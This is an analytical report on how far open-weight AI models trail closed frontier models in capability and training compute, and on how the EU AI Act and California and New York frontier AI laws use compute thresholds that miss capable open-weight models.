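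| Growth in effective compute per year | Effective gap | Advantage if compute gap is 3 | Advantage if compute gap is 10 | Advantage if compute gap is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 35 |
| 15-fold | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 24 |
| 50-fold | 3.7 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |

A value below 1 means the closed developer is more efficient. Compute gaps of threefold, tenfold and 60-fold are all possible. An estimated tenfold gap could be threefold if the closed model's estimate is too high by a factor of three, and 60-fold is roughly the upper end for the largest models of late 2026.

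The choice of lag matters just as much. With 15-fold annual growth and a tenfold compute gap, a six-month lag implies a 2.6-fold advantage, while a nine-month lag, the middle of the range for private benchmarks, implies only a 1.3-fold advantage. If the private benchmarks are accurate, there is therefore little advantage left to explain.

The 15-fold growth rate is at least consistent with the ECI. The closed frontier rose from about 126 with GPT-4 to about 159 with GPT-5.5 Pro in 37 months. This is equivalent to effective compute growing about 8-fold a year at the first LLaMA family's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, or about 22-fold a year at the flatter rate of 8 points.

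The efficiency advantage of open-weight models can also be estimated from the gap in ECI scores, without using a time lag. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between the best closed and open-weight models in early 2026, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, an 8-point gap equals a 4.6-fold gap in effective compute, so a tenfold gap in actual compute implies a 2.2-fold efficiency advantage. If a tenfold increase adds only 8 points, the advantage disappears. These values are lower than the fourfold figure mainly because the four-month lag comes from the lenient 5% rule. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

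The efficiency advantage in this identity is a remainder, so it includes any real difference in how well developers use compute and every error in the scores and the compute estimates.

### Why the compute lag may be too long

The largest closed training runs have not produced the most capable models. The compute gap to Kimi K2.5 is 11-fold if GPT-5 represents the closed frontier and 86-fold if Grok 4 does, even though Grok 4 is less capable. This explains the most extreme disagreements between compute and scores, but not why a model can roughly match GPT-5 with a tenth of its compute.

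The best closed models have also needed much smaller increases in compute than the largest models. By current estimates, OpenAI used about three times as much compute for GPT-5 as for GPT-4, which was released 29 months earlier. That is an increase of about 1.6 times a year. If the speculative figure for GPT-5 is roughly right, most of the 24-point rise in ECI between the two models came from better methods, data and post-training. A developer that learned the same techniques could make much of the same progress without a larger training run.

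Efficiency gains shared by open and closed developers shorten the score-based lag but leave the compute lag unchanged. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency triples for everyone, a tenfold compute gap equals a compute lag of 17 months but a score-based lag of only 10. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the score-based lag falls to 7 months. For it to fall to 4 months, efficiency would have to grow 200-fold a year, far above the main estimates. Shared progress therefore explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

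Techniques also spread through a market for training tasks. According to Lambert (2026), *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, leading American developers pay very large sums for new reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks. Developers behind the frontier, many of them Chinese, can buy the same environments later at a steep discount. This saves them money and some of the research needed to design good tasks, but the training still takes as much compute. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the effect is.

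Undercounting the compute used for open-weight models would also make the compute lag too long. Z.ai made GLM 5.3 by further post-training GLM 5.2, with the same base model. KrASIA reports that scores rose from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench. A compute figure that covers only pre-training would be the same for both models. However, omitted post-training could explain a factor of two only if it used as much compute as pre-training. Where developers have disclosed enough to check, post-training has usually used a few percent of pre-training compute, and rough estimates for Kimi K3 go no higher than about a quarter.

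Chinese developers may also have more chips than outsiders assume. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand suggest that these developers' access to restricted chips grew substantially over the previous six to nine months, including through data centers in countries such as Malaysia. They also point out that these developers have few users to serve, which leaves more chips for research and training. Extra chips don't change a training-compute estimate based on token counts, but they could support experiments and reinforcement learning that the estimate omits.

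Errors in the closed models' compute figures could matter more than anything missing from the open-weight figures. If GPT-5 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train instead of 6.6 × 10²⁵, the gap between it and K2.5 would be 3.4-fold, and a four-month lag would imply only a 1.4-fold efficiency advantage. An error of that size is well within the estimate's uncertainty.

### Why the score-based lag may be too short

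Learning from stronger models gives open-weight developers an advantage that closed leaders lack, because no one has a stronger model for them to learn from. If distillation saves several times the compute, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses, it could account for all of the factor of four. The score-based lag would still correctly reflect what the open-weight model can do, but it would overstate how well its developer could do without a stronger model to learn from.

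There are reasons to doubt that distillation contributes this much. Lambert and Brand note that large reinforcement learning runs involve tens of millions of attempts, and argue that having the strongest closed models grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. Researchers who compare teacher models also haven't found that the strongest one reliably produces the best training data. And if copying were enough, anyone could match GLM or Kimi by training on their outputs. American open-weight developers have access to both, but Lambert and Brand (2026), in *Podcast #21*, put American open-weight models eight to nine months behind the closed frontier before Ergo, compared with four to six months for Chinese ones. Distillation probably supplies part of the efficiency advantage, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

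Training an open-weight model towards known tests makes the score-based lag too short, because the scores then exaggerate what the model can do. Epoch AI names this as one of two reasons its own estimate may understate the gap. The best evidence for it is the difference of roughly four months between the lags on public and private benchmarks, which were calculated with the same procedure.

Developers can get this effect without training on the test questions. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how developers can build training environments that closely resemble a benchmark's tasks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says that many companies buy data for benchmarks where they are behind. Closed developers do this too, but Z.ai has a stronger incentive because its results on popular benchmark indexes directly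 affect its share price.

But the private benchmarks may overstate the lag. Some evaluators run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and setup mistakes can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, which could have raised its models' results. The private tests also include more puzzles and abstract reasoning than the public ones, so some of the difference could reflect open-weight models' real weaknesses in those areas. Even if only half of the extra four months comes from training towards tests, correcting for it would lengthen a four-month lag to six and cut the implied efficiency advantage from 4.1 to 2.6.

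The measured lag in cyber capability depends heavily on the benchmark. In August 2026, Z.ai reported that GLM 5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and so with no lag, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Two months later, Epoch AI's Cyber ECI placed the same model six to seven months behind. The two results may differ because CyberGym tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, while the Cyber ECI consists mostly of exploit tests. Z.ai acknowledges that the model is better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, so the discrepancy does not necessarily mean that Z.ai trained towards CyberGym.

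Closed developers also wait longer to release finished models. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Mythos, about half as long as GPT-4's. They assume that training ended in mid-February 2026 and count to the release of Fable. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases its models within days of finishing them, and this speed is the largest reason why Chinese developers appear to stay near the frontier. While an American company tests a finished model, its Chinese rivals can keep improving theirs.

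Release delays explain less of the disagreement than this suggests, because they affect both lags. Suppose closed developers finish their models four months before release and open-weight developers release theirs immediately. Measured from the end of training, a four-month score-based lag becomes eight months, but the compute lag also grows by four months, because the closed developers' unreleased models will have used more compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, those four months turn a tenfold compute gap into a 17-fold one. The effective gap is 15^(8/12), or 6.1, so open-weight developers still look more efficient, but their implied advantage falls from a factor of 4.1 to 2.8.

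Some closed models are released only to selected customers or not at all. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially restricted, was around seven months ahead of the trend on the Cyber ECI. A comparison limited to public models would have missed this lead. Interconnects (2026) predicts that closed developers will delay access to their best models more often, partly to prevent distillation. Open-weight developers are also introducing delays, which partly offsets this. Z.ai first gave GLM 5.3 to selected security partners, and Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service before publishing the weights.

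### Will a wider compute gap widen the capability gap?

Epoch AI's Anson Ho argues that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. Copying and distillation help, but he doubts that they can make up for having a tenth of the compute. A four-month lag is compatible with this view, because if efficiency makes up a factor of four, a tenfold compute gap still leaves the open-weight developer behind by a factor of 2.5 in effective compute. Ho thinks the lag has been fairly constant because the overall compute gap hasn't changed much.

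Ho expects that to change in the short run. American companies are building data centers with millions of chips, while export controls and limited domestic production hold back Chinese developers. He therefore thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years and could widen. He quotes Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, as saying the gap may already be "actually widening". Ho is less certain about the longer run and describes his evidence as "pretty limited".

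Lambert has repeatedly found open-weight models closer to the frontier than he expected. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) wondered whether scaling laws were the reason, since capability rises with the logarithm of compute. The arithmetic partly supports this explanation. At the LLaMA rate, widening a compute gap from tenfold to 20-fold adds only 3.6 ECI points, which is hard to detect when each model's score is uncertain by several points. Widening it from tenfold to 50-fold would add more than 8 points, an increase that would be hard to miss because it is about as large as the entire current gap.

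In April, Interconnects called it surprising that differences in compute for training and research had not widened the gap, especially since mid-2025. By July, Lambert thought the gap was moving in the opposite direction from his prediction. In his podcast with Brand, he considers whether Chinese developers can improve their models for less money because of lower costs, better-trained researchers or the easier task of catching up. However, saving money would show up as an efficiency advantage per FLOP only if the developers also needed less compute.

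Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis make the strongest case that open-weight models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and choose different benchmarks for each, because old tests become too easy. For each era, they measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model.

| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time |
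|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM 5.2 | 6 months |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to match an era's first model halves with each era. This conclusion depends on starting the third era with Claude Opus 4.5, which they chose because experts regard it as the first reliable agent. GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests, and the time fell by only about 30% when measured against that model. Three eras are also few for a trend. Matching the first model of an era is easier than keeping up with the latest one, and the two leading closed developers together now release a model every 51 days on average, compared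 with every 213 days in the first era.

SemiAnalysis doesn't claim that compute has stopped mattering, and its staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on the firm's combined tests. Lambert quotes Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, as saying in November 2026 that Moonshot is probably as skilled as the American developers but has "a big deficit in compute and deployment". Patel also notes that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have regularly fallen behind Chinese developers despite spending more. Their record shows that ample compute doesn't guarantee a leading model, but not that a developer can take the lead without it.

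It is unclear whether the gap has grown or shrunk. The average lag on the ECI grew from three months to four and the gap from 7 points to 8, but these changes could easily be noise. On both public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI's cyber tests and SemiAnalysis's eras show the lag shrinking. Extrapolating any of these trends is risky. In *Prediction*, a blog post from the AI company Doubleword, Dborin predicted that a frontier open-weight model would come out on December 3, 2026, but on that day the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

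### Observations that could settle the dispute

The next new kind of capability will be a clear test of SemiAnalysis's trend. If the time to catch up halves again, an open-weight model should match the first closed model with that capability within about three months. Ho's argument implies this is unlikely, because the training run alone could take that long.

If compute is the main constraint, a widening compute gap should eventually lengthen the lag on most kinds of tests. Lambert instead expects open-weight models to keep pace on established benchmarks, particularly in coding, but to struggle with specialized work in areas such as law, accounting and healthcare, where training data is more private. Closed developers may also learn from how customers use their agents, an advantage that requires customers as well as compute. Measuring the lag separately for coding and professional work,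 using private tests, would help distinguish the two views.

A shortage of money could have the same effect as a shortage of chips. In April 2026, Interconnects predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would face funding difficulties as soon as later that year, and that these would affect their models three to nine months afterwards. If these developers fall behind in 2027, it will matter whether their training compute stopped growing first, and whether that was because chips were unavailable or because they couldn't afford them.

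Restrictions on distillation offer another way to test whether it provides most of open-weight models' efficiency advantage. Anthropic published an account of its distillation defenses in October 2026, and OpenAI followed in November. If the defenses work and distillation does provide most of the advantage, the next generation of open-weight models should fall further behind in scores at the same compute gap. If the defenses work but the score gap changes little, that would support Lambert's view that distillation isn't the main factor.

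Ho and Lambert also disagree about the effect of AI systems that help develop their successors. Epoch AI's Ho thinks the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stays the same, because closed developers can run more copies of better models on their own research. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, considers claims that this will give closed developers an unassailable lead "overblown". He argues that it could even help their rivals if the process depends on data from users, since developers that release new models sooner could benefit more. Ho's view would gain support if the score-based lag grew while the ratio of training compute stayed constant, provided that research compute had not diverged in the meantime.

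## What does the gap mean for laws that use compute thresholds?

No open-weight model is known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's frontier AI laws, so for now both laws seem to cover only closed models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Llama 3.1-405B is well above it, while several stronger open-weight models are below it or so close that their status depends on what counts as training compute.

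### What the thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

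Open-weight developers also lose two exemptions once a model crosses 10²⁵. Below the threshold, a developer that uses a free and open-source license doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Meta's Llama license wouldn't qualify for these exemptions because it requires very large companies to ask Meta for permission. A foreign company can't avoid the act by giving its model away, since uploading the weights to a public repository normally counts as placing the model on the EU market.

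Developers have to estimate a model's total compute before pre-training starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1-405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

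The EU amended the act in July 2026, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk AI systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the 10²⁵ threshold among the amendments.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers of these models must publish a report on each new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally.

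New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that copies most of California's definitions, including the 10²⁶ threshold, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act banned large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that ban, so both state laws now rely on transparency and reporting.

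Congress has passed no comparable law, and it is unclear whether a federal rule would use compute. Cooley notes that the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, which could affect both acts.

### What counts toward the total

| Compute used for | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| An earlier model that the developer trained further | Counts | Counts |
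| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded text | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher of a distilled model | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Research experiments and failed data-generation trials | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

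The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. For a distilled model, the EU total includes the compute used to train the student and to generate private text with the teacher, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

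That rule is hard to apply when the teacher model belongs to a rival. If Moonshot did train on 34 billion tokens from Claude, it would have to count the compute Anthropic used to generate them. Moonshot doesn't know how many active parameters Claude has, so it could only guess at that compute, which would probably be roughly 0.3% of the threshold.

According to JD Supra, a legal news service, New York's original act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. The developer also had to have spent more than $100 million on compute in total. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would just have met the $5 million threshold, at about $5.3 million assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour.

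The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the clause covering models that learned from a teacher model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That clause was the most direct way a state law could have covered open-weight models that learned from closed ones, but it would have been hard to enforce. New York would have had to show that the teacher model's training exceeded the threshold, which closed developers rarely disclose enough to establish, and that the student model learned from it.

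The state laws count integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Under the EU guidelines, a floating-point operation counts the same at any precision, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

### A small example of the EU count

The Italian company Engineering Group published its calculation for EngGPT2, an open-weight model with 16 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, multiplied the chip-hours of each training phase by the A100's peak speed and the utilization they measured:

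| Phase | A100 hours | Utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Adaptation to long texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Further training on selected data | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Post-training | 4,000 | Varied | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | About 250,000 | | 5.7 × 10²² |

The systemic-risk threshold is about 175 times this total. As a check, 6ND gives 4.5 × 10²² FLOP for 2.5 trillion tokens, about a fifth less than the total. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%.

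Ciarfaglia and colleagues classify EngGPT2 as a general-purpose model under the act, although its compute is also below the Commission's 10²³ guideline for that class. The classification can still be right, because the Commission allows it for a model that is unusually versatile for its compute, but it doesn't follow from their compute calculation. The calculation also leaves out synthetic data generation, which the EU count would have to include if the company had trained on private synthetic text.

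### Is DeepSeek V4-Pro above the EU threshold?

V4-Pro's pre-training took 9.4 to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so another 3 to 6% would bring the total to 10²⁵.

Post-training could be enough to push V4-Pro's total past 10²⁵ FLOP. If it cost a tenth as much as pre-training (for DeepSeek-V3.2 it cost at least that much), it added roughly 1.4 to 5.7% to the FLOP, bringing the total to between 9.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.03 × 10²⁵. Attention's comparisons between tokens, which 6ND leaves out, also count and could add a few percent. If DeepSeek had used V3 to write an eighth of V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens and kept that text private, generating it would by itself have pushed the total past 10²⁵.

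It is less clear how to count the specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into V4-Pro. The Commission lets developers leave out the training of "parent" models used in distillation, even when the parent is the same model as the student. Read literally, this rule would let DeepSeek omit much of its post-training. But the Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training as part of that model's lifecycle. It wants developers to count whatever contributes to the model's capabilities, which would include the specialists' training.

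V4-Pro is probably slightly above the threshold if the specialists' compute counts, and could be on either side if it doesn't. The 30% margin adds to the uncertainty, because a developer could report 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.2 × 10²⁵. However, the developer must also notify the Commission if it can foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold.

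An analyst could also mistakenly put V4-Pro far over the threshold by using the guidelines' formula for dense models, which is six times the total parameters times the tokens. With V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion total parameters, that formula would give about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above even the state thresholds.

The compute threshold alone doesn't decide whether a model is classed as a systemic-risk model. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, and DeepSeek could point out that V4-Pro was about eight and a half months behind the closed frontier on the ECI. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If V4-Pro is below the threshold, the Commission can still designate it as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities or impact.

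### Which open-weight models are above 10²⁵?

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Position relative to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Probably above |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | K3 probably 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ | Probably above |
| Amazon Ergo | Perhaps about 10²⁵ | Unclear |
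| DeepSeek V4-Pro | At least 9.4 × 10²⁴ before post-training | Very close |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7 to 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Below |

All these models appear to have been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that level. Grok 3, at an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would become the first open-weight model above the state thresholds if xAI published its weights.

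Whether K3 and Ergo cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP depends on how many tokens they were trained on, which is undisclosed. K3 would cross it at about 16 trillion tokens and Ergo at about 30 trillion.

A company that modifies someone else's open-weight model usually takes on the original developer's EU duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This may leave a loophole near the threshold. Another company could add 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to V4-Pro, bringing the total to almost 1.3 × 10²⁵, and still be under the one-third limit. However, that limit is only indicative, and the Commission judges each case separately.

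### Thresholds miss capable models that took little compute

GPT-5's ECI is only slightly higher than Kimi K2.5's, but by current estimates GPT-5 is above the EU threshold and K2.5 is below it. Llama 3.1-405B is also above the threshold, although it scores about 20 points lower than both.

The state thresholds can miss capable closed models too. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5, but by current estimates only GPT-4.5 is above 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer because it trained GPT-4.5, but the transparency reports are mandatory only for models above the threshold.

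Better algorithms make this problem worse every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer in early 2026 could match an early-2023 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Lawmakers would then have to lower a threshold at that rate to keep covering models at a fixed level of danger, but raise it about fivefold a year to cover only the largest models, whose training compute has grown that fast.

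A fixed threshold covers more models over time. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528, depending on investment and how many companies train models near the frontier.

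In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to change its threshold, but that it hadn't committed to doing so. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would keep the number of regulated models manageable but also remove the presumption of systemic risk from every open-weight model in the table. With a compute gap of tenfold or more, a threshold just below the training compute of the largest closed models will miss open-weight models that are only months behind them in capability.

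### Compute as a first filter

The argument for keeping a compute threshold is that it can apply before there is a model to test. The European Commission acknowledges that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but considers it the most suitable single criterion at present because developers can estimate it fairly easily. A small company can tell at once that it is far below the threshold, as Engineering Group did, without paying for safety tests.

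On this view, a threshold only determines which models regulators look at first. The EU then corrects the threshold's errors by letting developers contest the status of models above it and by designating dangerous models below it. The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks as technology changes.

Designation works less well for open-weight models. The extra duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision, and by then people may have copied the weights. The Commission could order the developer of a closed model to restrict access to it, but it couldn't recall copies of open weights. To make up for the threshold when a capable open-weight model falls below it, the Commission would have to identify the model before release, perhaps from the developer's own tests or forecasts.

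It isn't clear that the Commission is developing such criteria quickly. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note gave reviewing the compute threshold higher priority than developing criteria for systemic risk. For open-weight models, the criteria are probably more important, because no single FLOP threshold can separate K2.5 from much weaker models with similar compute.

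California has no equivalent power to designate a model below its threshold. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify who meets it. A compute threshold is simple and developers can tell in advance whether they will cross it, but it is hard for outsiders to verify when developers keep their token counts secret. The legislature also recognized in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may eventually pose catastrophic risks, and that California may then need another law.
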